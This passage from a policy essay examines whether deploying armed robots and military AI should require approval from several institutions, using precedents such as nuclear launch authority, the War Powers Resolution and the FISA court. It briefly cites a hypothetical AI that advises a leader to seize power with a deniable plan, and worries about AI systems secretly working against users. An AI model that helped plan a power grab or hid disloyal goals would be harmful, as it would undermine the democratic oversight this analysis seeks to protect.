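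One commander can still make a terrible mistake. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was a fighter descending towards them, although it was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. The *Vincennes* also told the task force commander that it intended to fire, and he agreed. His approval didn't prevent the mistake, probably because he was relying on what the crew told him. A limit written in advance might have helped, for example by blocking automatic fire at any aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code. (An enemy could fake the code, so the captain might need a way to override the block.)

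Outside bodies should therefore help to set such limits and then leave the interceptions to the crew.

### Sending robots into the capital

Suppose the president asks to move the 600 patrol robots to the capital, saying that rioters are about to storm a ministry. The robots might prevent some damage if they came at once. But human police and soldiers can go immediately, while parliament considers whether to send the robots as well.

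Suppose a coup would be 1,000 times as harmful as delaying the robots in a real emergency, and the approval rule would stop half of all coup attempts. Let *q* be the probability that a request is part of a coup. The rule is worth having when 0.5 × 1,000*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above about 0.2% (one request in 500). These values are invented, but even if a coup were only 100 times as harmful, the threshold would be about 2%. For interceptors, *q* is practically zero and a delay could kill hundreds of people, so by the same calculation the crew should not need outside approval.

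Delay at home can still be dangerous, as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 showed. The Capitol Police chief asked the District of Columbia National Guard for help at 1:49 pm. William Walker, who commanded the Guard, testified that permission to send his troops reached him at 5:08, more than three hours later. Everyone whose permission he needed belonged to one chain of command under the president, so unity of command doesn't guarantee speed. But if the law had also required Congress to approve sending human troops, lawmakers would have had to vote while hiding from the mob. This is a strong reason to require shared approval only for robots.

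### The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the long debate about who should be able to order an American nuclear strike. The president can order one alone, an arrangement that began partly as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman ordered the generals not to drop any more atomic bombs without his express permission.

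Defenders of sole authority rely heavily on the need for speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. A president who wanted to launch American missiles before the attack destroyed them might have only a few minutes to decide. But this argument is much stronger for retaliation than for a first strike, which a president would usually have more time to consider.

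In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed requiring two certifications before the military could carry out a nuclear first strike. The secretary of defence would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

Requiring signed certificates from two officials would slow down an impulsive president and give officers a clear reason to wait. But this is internal approval, because the president can dismiss both officials. Finding replacements willing to sign might still take long enough for others to intervene. The certificates would be a weaker safeguard on robots in a capital, because a president planning a coup could appoint loyal officials months beforehand.

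Some Democrats in Congress want to require outside consent for a nuclear first strike. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey first introduced their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2016 and have reintroduced it several times. It would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The 2017 text left a large gap by letting the president determine whether the enemy had already launched a nuclear attack. A president could therefore avoid the vote by claiming that the enemy had launched one. A president might similarly avoid a ban on using robots domestically by calling protesters invaders.

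In 2021 nearly three dozen House Democrats asked President Biden to consider other arrangements for authorizing nuclear launches, including one that would require the agreement of the vice president and the speaker of the House. The president can't dismiss either of them. Two officials can respond much faster than Congress can declare war, so this might be a better model than a full vote for urgent decisions about robots.

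None of the bills has become law, probably for several reasons. Some US allies depend on the threat that America might use nuclear weapons first if an enemy with a larger conventional army invaded them, and they might doubt that threat if Congress had to vote. Opponents also argue that Congress would be taking over the commander in chief's role. Nearly all the bills' sponsors have been Democrats, and presidents of both parties have kept the power. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had publicly worried about Trump's judgment before the committee held a hearing on the subject in November 2017, the first in Congress for about four decades. But he said afterwards that he saw no legislative solution at that point.

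At that hearing, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led the nuclear forces, testified that officers could refuse an illegal launch order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know. The last check on a nuclear order is therefore an officer's refusal, and it is uncertain whether that would stop the launch.

A White House rule from 2024, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum on military AI "and associated guidance", which probably includes this rule. In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress separately adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a nuclear order. Both rules keep people involved in carrying out the president's nuclear orders,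 but neither gives anyone outside the executive branch a say in those orders.

Requiring shared approval to use armed robots at home should face fewer military objections than requiring it for a nuclear first strike. No ally depends on America's ability to send armed robots into American cities, and the president could still send human troops. Objections should also be weaker because no president yet commands a robot army, whereas presidents had controlled nuclear weapons alone for about 70 years before Lieu and Markey introduced their bill.

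## Could a determined leader get around the approvals?

A leader with a loyal party and several years to prepare could probably get around most of these approvals. Existing checks on war and surveillance have often failed without anyone openly breaking a law. Approval rules would still slow a takeover and force the leader to involve more people, and they are most useful before the leader has an army that obeys no one else.

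### Approvers from the leader's own party

On AXRP, Davidson contrasted a military coup, which is sudden, with an "executive coup", in which an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody is left to check him. He gives Venezuela and Hungary as examples of executive coups, which he thinks mature democracies resist much less well than military ones. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 with about 53% of the vote, which was enough to write a new constitution. If Hungarian law had required a two-thirds parliamentary vote to send robots into Budapest, his party could have approved the deployment alone.

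A government can also put pressure on its own legislators. In November 2001, some members of Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition opposed sending German troops to the war in Afghanistan. Schröder combined the request with a vote of confidence, so rejecting it would have brought down the government. He got 336 votes, two more than he needed. The Bundestag seems never to have refused a government's request to send troops abroad, although governments may avoid requesting missions they expect it to reject.

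In the United States, the House voted 219 to 212 in March 2026 to block a resolution against the new war with Iran. Only two Republicans supported the resolution (Council on Foreign Relations, *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War*). In June, four Republican senators voted to end the war. One of them, Bill Cassidy, had recently lost his primary after Trump endorsed an opponent (East Idaho News, *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran*, 2026), so he had less to fear from the president. Party loyalty took almost four months to weaken as the war became unpopular, whereas lawmakers might have only hours to stop a coup.

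One remedy is to require consent from the opposition as well as a majority. Forethought recommends sharing information about powerful AI with legislators from all major parties, and a law could also give those legislators a vote on sending robots into the capital. The president would then need approval from at least one person who wants him to lose the next election. But the opposition might refuse a reasonable request just to embarrass him.

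Staggered terms would also help. If a commission had nine members and one seat came open every two years, a president who couldn't dismiss members would need at least eight years to appoint a majority. In 2025, however, Trump dismissed members of several independent US commissions, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued.

### Emergencies that don't end

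The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is probably the closest thing in American law to an approval rule for military force. A president who sends troops into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days, or 90 if the troops need time to withdraw safely, unless Congress authorizes it. If Congress does nothing, the operation becomes unlawful, much as it would under O'Keefe's default ban.

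Presidents have avoided triggering the deadline. They submitted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, but only one cited the clause that triggers it. That report concerned the rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces seized in 1975, and the fighting was over by the time Congress received it. Presidents have also disputed what counts as hostilities. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya did not qualify as hostilities.

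The Iran war tested the deadline again. The president notified Congress on 2 March 2026, so the 60 days ended on 1 May, according to CBS News. That day the White House told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects this argument and says the war violated the deadline. In July Trump declared the ceasefire over, and American air strikes continued. If every pause restarted the 60 days, a president could keep resuming a war without Congress's approval by pausing before each deadline.

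This is another reason permissions for robots should end on a fixed date. But legislatures can also keep extending emergencies. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France's parliament extended the state of emergency six times, so it lasted almost two years. Parliament then wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

South Africa's constitution makes such habits harder to form. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time, but every later extension needs 60%. A similar rule for robots in the capital would require broader agreement to keep them there longer.

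### When approval becomes a formality

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has long had a reputation as a "rubber stamp". The Washington Times (2018) reports that it rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years. The court's figures for 2025, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent to Congress, vary widely depending on which applications one counts.

| Applications in 2025 | Total | Approved without changes | Changed | Refused in part | Refused in full |
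|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed, for electronic surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |
| Final, including electronic surveillance | 250 | 242 | 8 | None reported | 0 |

The court's defenders say it corrects applications before the government files the final version. The government must normally submit a proposal at least seven days before it wants a decision, and can change or withdraw it if the court raises concerns. The figures support this defence, since the court changed or refused 100 of the 257 proposals (39%) at least in part, but changed only 3% of the final applications.

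The older figures need the same caution. The Washington Times reports that the court refused 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017 alone. The increase from the earlier total of 21 may not show a change of attitude, because the two counts probably measure different things. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that a 2015 law requires the courts' administrators to publish their own statistics. The administrators count proposals, while the earlier total probably includes only final applications.

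These figures don't measure how important the changes were, or how often the court believed something false. The court usually hears only the government's side. In 2016 and 2017 it approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in them. A court or parliament that approved robot deployments would likewise depend on the executive's account.

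A high approval rate could mean that the approvers correct bad requests early or that they sign everything. Auditors could find out which by occasionally submitting a fake unlawful request that no robot would carry out. If approvers caught only half of these fakes, there would be about a 97% chance that they would approve at least one of the first five. The law could also require someone to argue against every real request, as outside lawyers sometimes do in the surveillance court.

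The number of requests matters too. The surveillance court handles about one application per working day. Approvers would probably take a request to send armed robots into the capital more seriously if such requests came once a year instead of every day.

### Forces outside the rule

A leader can also build a force that the approval rule doesn't cover. In 1984 Congress barred US intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. President Reagan's National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied anyway, with money from Saudi Arabia, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. They argued that the ban didn't apply to the council.

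The main US bills on military AI restrict only the Pentagon or the armed forces, so an intelligence agency or the Department of Homeland Security could buy 600 patrol robots without the vote that Gillibrand's bill might require. A president could also hire a private company that owned such robots, or borrow them from a friendly government. A better law would cover any armed robot inside the country, whoever owned it. It should also cover unarmed robots that someone could quickly arm, as Forethought recommends.

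A secret force would be illegal under such a law, but someone would have to discover it. The Contra operation depended on pilots, bankers and arms dealers. It began to unravel in October 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its supply planes and captured a crew member. Advanced AI could replace many of the people who might be caught or talk. The factory, its electricity use and the warehouse full of robots would be harder to hide, so inspectors would probably learn more from these than from the leader's paperwork.

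### Open defiance

In June 2026, for the first time since the War Powers Resolution became law, both chambers of Congress directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities, as Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reports. The administration did not comply. Mediafax's *Senatul SUA blochează încercarea de a opri războiul lui Trump cu Iranul* counts 21 votes on war powers resolutions between the start of the war and 19 November, including these:

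| Month | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| March | Blocked a resolution, 219 to 212 | Rejected a resolution |
| June | Passed, 215 to 208 | Passed, 50 to 48 |
| July | Passed, 214 to 208 | Rejected, 49 to 47 |
| September | Passed, 220 to 204 | Rejected, 50 to 49 |
| November | No vote reported | Rejected, 51 to 48 |

Congress has struggled to find anyone to enforce the June resolution. In July, Representative Gregory Meeks proposed that the House require its speaker to sue the president, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*. Speaker Mike Johnson belongs to the president's party and showed no interest in getting Congress more involved. An Iranian-American group sued the president in September. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* notes that courts often dismiss such cases, either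 because the plaintiffs can't prove an injury that entitles them to sue or because judges leave the dispute to the elected branches.

The Democrats' election victory may not settle the matter, because they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto on their own (Anderson, 2026, *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*). Trump vetoed resolutions on the wars in Yemen and Iran in his first term, and the Senate upheld both vetoes (Lynn, *Trump Says “I’m Gonna Be Vetoing a Lot of Things”*).

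Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) describe the president's conduct as defying Congress in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*. But the June resolution is weak evidence that presidents will defy a plainly binding law, because *INS v. Chadha* gave the White House a serious argument that the resolution had no legal force. The episode is better evidence that, in practice, Congress can't withdraw forces itself. It needs people in the executive branch to carry out its decision, or a court to order them to.

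If each robot had a lock that required the approvers' signatures, a president who ignored their vote would still need technicians to alter the robots. But if technicians had already altered them, or if the robots had been loyal to him from the start, neither a vote nor a court order would stop him. The approvers therefore have the best chance of stopping him while he still needs other people to build, test and install the robots.

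### Are most usurpers opportunists?

Forethought thinks that even removable safeguards would help, partly because many possible usurpers might be opportunists, who would seize power only if they could do it easily. In its example, a leader asks an unrestricted AI how to achieve his aims. The AI advises him to seize power and gives him a plan that would let him deny serious wrongdoing. Without access to that AI, he might never have considered a coup.

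This is plausible, but the report gives no data on how many usurpers are opportunists, and it explicitly makes no claims about how common would-be usurpers are. Its suggestion that safeguards might head off "the majority of coup attempts" is therefore a judgment, and it depends heavily on the share of opportunists. Suppose safeguards deter every opportunist and stop a quarter of determined usurpers. If 80% of usurpers are opportunists, the safeguards prevent 85% of coups, but if only 20% are, they prevent 40%.

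Singh argues that soldiers join the side they expect to win. If so, a safeguard that makes a power grab less likely to succeed should also make it harder to recruit accomplices. But a visible check doesn't deter every leader. In 2024, South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law even though the National Assembly could vote to end it.

Forethought also argues that no single party can remove certain safeguards, such as a supplier's contract, and that other powerful people would resist losing their say in decisions. The Anthropic dispute partly supports this. The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic drop its last two restrictions, but it could stop using Claude and punish the company. A contract therefore seems to be a weaker safeguard than a statute.

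The report's broadest argument is that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to support limits now. Rival parties share this interest because each might lose the next election. The argument is weaker once one leader expects to control the most powerful AI, so lawmakers would have to adopt the limits before then.

Removing a safeguard can also warn other people that something is wrong, but the warning would be ambiguous because governments drop rules for ordinary reasons too. Suppose 1% of leaders are planning a coup and all of them remove a safeguard, while 5% of the others remove one to save money or time. A leader who removes a safeguard would then have about a 17% chance of planning a coup. That is enough to justify an urgent investigation, but most of the leaders investigated would be innocent. The warning also has to come early enough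 for someone to act on it. Members of Congress objected loudly to the Iran war for months, but their objections didn't end it.

### Paralysis in a real attack

A rule that leaders can't easily evade could also stop them from defending the country. Ukraine's experience suggests that this risk is manageable, at least with some warning. Its constitution requires parliament to approve a declaration of martial law within two days. On 24 February 2022, parliament approved martial law within hours, with about 300 votes in favour, while Russian missiles were hitting the country.

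That vote is encouraging, but Ukraine's soldiers didn't have to wait for it before fighting back, and the country's lawmakers had weeks of warnings about an invasion. If an enemy destroyed parliament in a surprise attack, there might be nobody left to switch on the robots in the capital.

Each approver could have named successors in other cities, which would make it harder for an enemy to eliminate everyone who could approve an order. But a longer list could also help a plotter, who might arrest one official after another until he reached one willing to sign. The law could reduce this risk by letting successors act only after an independent court, or several officials in different regions, confirmed that the original approvers were dead or unreachable.

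### A committee that takes control

Taking sole control away from a president could give it to the approvers. Forethought warns that this could happen if AI is trained to defer completely to a committee.

The French Revolution produced a committee of this kind. In April 1793 the National Convention gave emergency powers for one month to the Committee of Public Safety, which was made up of nine of the Convention's members. The Convention kept renewing those powers, and by December the enlarged committee directed the ministers and generals. In July 1794 the Convention turned against Maximilien Robespierre, the committee's best-known member, and ordered his arrest. Armed supporters gathered in Paris to defend him, but most of them drifted away during the night, which robots trained to obey the committee would not have done.

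The danger depends on whether the approvers can give orders or only refuse them. In the two-of-three key scheme described earlier, any two holders who could also write orders would command all 600 patrol robots. Requiring the president's signature in addition to the two holders' signatures would be safer, because the holders could then block an order but couldn't launch an attack without him.

The people whose approval is required could still use refusal as blackmail, for example by declining to renew the border permission until parliament gave them more power. If the permission lasted several months, parliament would have time to replace them. Replacing them should take a large majority that includes the opposition, because otherwise the president's party could remove anyone who refused him.

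### Rivals without such rules

A country that requires approvals might fall behind one that doesn't. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much multi-institution approval would hold an army back, but Germany's four-year delay in arming its leased drones suggests that the effect can be substantial. Other armies used armed drones throughout that time. If a rival gained a four-year lead in much more capable weapons, catching up might be very hard.

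Unchecked forces can also endanger the governments that use them. Russia relied on Wagner, a private army outside the regular chain of command, for some of its hardest fighting in Ukraine. In June 2023 Wagner's leader turned against the defence ministry. His troops seized a military headquarters in Rostov and drove towards Moscow before he called them off. A rival that automated its army quickly and let one commander control it would risk a similar revolt, and fewer people would be able to refuse to take part.

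A leader who wants to remove the approvals will probably say that the approvals help the enemy, and sometimes he may be right. The legislature should therefore record how long each approval takes and which deployments it delays. The German delay came from a dispute over whether the army should have the weapon at all. Parliament could make it much easier for the army to buy robots and use them abroad, while still requiring strict approval to send them into the country's capital.

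## Who supports these proposals, and who opposes them?

Most Americans polled, many governments, and several research and advocacy groups support keeping people in control of AI weapons. Support for requiring a second institution's consent is narrow. Outside Congress, there seem to be only two clear calls for Congress to approve individual AI systems or weapons, and nobody seems to have called for authorization keys shared between branches of government. Most of the published positions are American, so the true count could be higher.

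### Research and advocacy groups

O'Keefe made one of the two calls. He works at the Institute for Law & AI, but he proposed congressional approval on his own behalf, and the proceedings of the institute's 2025 workshop don't claim a consensus even on law-following AI. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict made the other call. He wants Congress to vote on autonomous weapons.

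Forethought comes next closest with its tentative idea of multi-party authorization, though the parties might all answer to the president.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants Congress to pass a permanent law on human oversight of autonomous weapons. In a letter to the armed services committees, the group complained that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on these weapons at any time "with no vote in Congress". Under the proposed law, an operator would need enough time and information "to exercise genuine judgment" about each target, but Congress would have no say over particular weapons.

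The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, also supports human control. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre argues that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster and get better at checking that it works. His reasons are mostly military. The US military can lose the use of a weapon it doesn't trust, as it did in 2003, when it effectively took the Patriot system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq after a battery shot down a second friendly aircraft. Scharre also warns that an AI system might secretly work against its user, which he calls a new kind of insider threat. Forethought has a similar worry about secret loyalties, but Scharre proposes better testing and monitoring, without an outside approver.

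In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called for "robust guardrails" in the 2027 defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The center supports legal limits, which Congress could set without voting on a particular system.

Even critics who think human control is too weak usually ask for it to be strengthened. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a specialist named Tsotniashvili, who thinks Congress should write the Pentagon's directive into law but worries that oversight could become "ceremonial". He wants more specific rules and ways to hold people accountable. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) asks whether an operator who has to check hundreds of AI recommendations in a hurry can really exercise judgment. It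 finds five kinds of safeguard that recur across six Senate bills (human judgment, trained operators, testing, monitoring, and bans on the riskiest uses), but consent from another institution is not one of them.

### A small circle

The people who worry most about AI-enabled coups are few and closely connected. Forethought's policy agenda promotes O'Keefe's idea of law-following AI. Forethought also published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which raises the same worry about automated armies. These endorsements therefore count for less than the same number of independent ones.

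Forethought says far fewer people work on irresponsible government use of AI than on AI that pursues goals its developers never intended, though it considers the two about equally dangerous. It wants a coalition that includes constitutional lawyers, civil liberties groups and national security think tanks as well as "the EA/safety crowd", meaning AI safety researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). It also suggests that researchers at AI companies organize and pledge not to work on certain uses. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945 and which supported civilian control of atomic energy.

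Chappell is a useful exception because his organisation works on protecting civilians in war. A wider coalition might be possible if people worried about bombed schools and people worried about coups both want Congress to vote on autonomous weapons. But they may want it to vote on different weapons, since a civilian-protection group would probably care most about those for use abroad, while a vote to prevent a coup has to cover robots at home.

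### AI companies

Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their bans on military use of their models, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, but the charter doesn't name any institution that should approve military uses.

Anthropic's written policy goes further. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic argues, much as Forethought does, that such seizures used to need the cooperation of many people, who could refuse, and that Claude should refuse as some of them might have. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some specialized models don't fully fit it, so a military version might follow different rules.

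The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to supporting a role for other institutions. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that a handful of people might one day operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggested that stronger oversight might have to involve branches of government other than the executive. The suggestion is tentative, and such oversight might not include a power to refuse approval. Anthropic sells AI to the military, and Amodei has a commercial interest in limits set by Congress because they would bind its competitors too.

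### Officers and civil liberties groups

Serving commanders tend to stress human responsibility. Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said during the Iran war that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of force, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. He also praised AI for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's best-known AI project, said in February 2026 that Anthropic's two limits were reasonable. Neither man called for military AI systems to require approval from outside the Pentagon.

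A survey of ordinary American servicemembers about unlawful orders offers some indirect support for giving Congress a role. In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, Oberfield (2026) found that a message defending democracy made them more willing to disobey when it came from members of both parties in Congress, but had no effect when it came from military leaders. The survey didn't mention AI, and what people tell a researcher may differ from what they would do under orders. But it suggests that a refusal by Congress could influence the technicians and operators whom a president still needs. A party-line vote might have less effect, because the message Oberfield tested was bipartisan.

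Civil liberties groups have mostly concentrated on surveillance. Demand Progress (2026), for example, campaigns against letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology. The Brennan Center wants Congress to approve any long domestic deployment of troops, which would cover soldiers with robots, but the proposal isn't about AI.

### Other governments

Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons have asked for human control or a ban. By January 2019, 28 countries supported a ban on "killer robots" (Common Dreams, *Call for Global Ban as Poll Shows Overwhelming Public Opposition*, 2019). Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of these weapons, but the United States, Russia and South Korea opposed the treaty. Later in 2019, a UN expert group endorsed principles that include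 human supervision and considering risks during design.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting where, for how long and on what scale armies may use the rest. These limits resemble those a parliament might set for activating patrol robots, but the Red Cross would let each country decide who enforces them.

The summits on responsible military AI have produced only voluntary statements. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a statement that people remain responsible for the military use of AI. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a new declaration, and the United States and China did not. The declaration encouraged clear chains of command, which suits a single commander better than several approvers. At the UN talks in September 2026, negotiators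 weakened even the rule that a person should verify each target.

The Belfer Center finds no binding global agreement on military AI. It lists principles that the United States, Britain, India and NATO have adopted, such as reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. None of these principles specifies which institutions inside a country must consent. This omission is weak evidence of opposition, since treaties generally bind a country as a whole and let it choose how to make decisions internally. Multi-institution approval would probably have to spread through national laws.

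### Who supports which claim

The table includes only positions from outside Congress.

| Claim | Supporters |
|---|---|
| A human must control lethal force | ARI, CNAS, Anthropic, Austria, Brazil, Chile |
| Defence officials must approve each autonomous weapon | Tsotniashvili, by writing the existing directive into law |
| Several people must approve, though they may not be independent | Forethought |
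| Congress must approve particular systems or weapons | O'Keefe, Chappell |
| Branches of government must share authorization keys | Apparently nobody |

### What the polls asked

In the polls below, pollsters asked Americans about human control, a treaty, and the rights of AI companies, but not whether a legislature or court should have to approve an AI weapon.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked about human control, as did Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which a technology think tank commissioned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about choosing targets. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about a treaty. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*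 (2026) and Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) asked about companies that refuse military uses of their AI.

| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 adults, March 2026 | Must a human operator approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life? | 53% strongly and 20% somewhat support this |
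| Morning Consult | 1,976 adults, February 2026 | Should a human always make the final decision before any lethal force? | 79% yes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397 adults, March 2026 | Should the military use AI to select targets? | 51% oppose, 36% support |
| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | Should the US work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it? | 74% in favour |
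| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, March 2026 | What if a company doesn't want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | 42% let the company decide, 23% want a compromise, 17% let the military use it |
| Demand Progress | 1,251 likely voters, March 2026 | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations? | 53% no |

The treaty question is probably the best test of considered opinion, because people read arguments for and against before answering. It is also the only question that involved an institution outside the US government, although that institution would enforce a ban rather than approve weapons. Support for the treaty had fallen from 81% the year before.

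Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In ARI's poll, about 13% opposed requiring an operator's approval, but about 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. Some people who support human approval may therefore accept exceptions.

The survey question closest to multi-institution approval was about surveillance. In Morning Consult's survey, 46% said the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court's warrant. People might also support requiring a court's consent for armed robots, since a warrant is a familiar kind of outside approval, but nobody seems to have asked them. Respondents to the same survey also said whom they trust most on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%, ahead of the military and AI companies at 14% each, and a quarter weren't sure.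 In the Change Research survey, some respondents who rejected all the listed answers wrote that Congress should set the rules.

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries outside the United States, including China, Germany and Taiwan. They asked people to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention got the lowest score in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. None of the six questions mentioned who should approve the system.

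Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to benefit society are much more likely to accept its military uses. This link was about four times as strong as the effect of moral opposition to killer robots, even for the fully autonomous system. If AI becomes more useful in daily life, public resistance to autonomous weapons may therefore weaken without any change in the weapons.

### The opponents' case

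The Pentagon hasn't publicly answered the calls for outside approval, but it opposes limits on military AI in general, first because of competition. It believes it needs the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of its rivals, according to CNAS. ARI notes that Hegseth wants to adopt AI at "wartime speed". On this view, American soldiers could die if China fields better weapons while Congress debates.

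Many Americans find it persuasive that the US should build AI weapons if other countries do. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 48% opposed developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had built these weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that US defence officials describe AI as a race against other countries.

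Autonomous weapons may also save lives. They can take over missions that would put soldiers in danger, and their supporters think they could kill fewer civilians. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, between 60% and 64% of respondents found each of the arguments against a treaty, including this one, convincing, but more found the arguments for a treaty convincing.

The strongest military objection is that a weapon that needs permission stops when an enemy jams its radio link, while one that can act alone continues its mission. ARI accepts this point even though it wants human control. Requiring several fresh signatures for every order would make the problem worse, because the weapon would depend on more people and connections.

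Opponents also have a democratic argument. Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, insisted on using AI for "all lawful purposes". The reasoning seems to be that elected representatives have already decided what is lawful and voters chose the president to command the armed forces, so an extra approver could block a lawful policy that voters wanted. This argument is stronger against a company's veto than against a vote in Congress, whose members voters also elect.

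The two sides disagree partly about what slows the military down. Scharre, who wants faster adoption, blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change, and thinks ethical rules have little to do with it. The Senate committee that endorsed human-judgment rules also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, according to the Arms Control Association. If Scharre is right, the Pentagon could speed up its purchasing while Congress still votes on robots for use at home. But a vote on every new weapon for use abroad could add to the delays he complains about.
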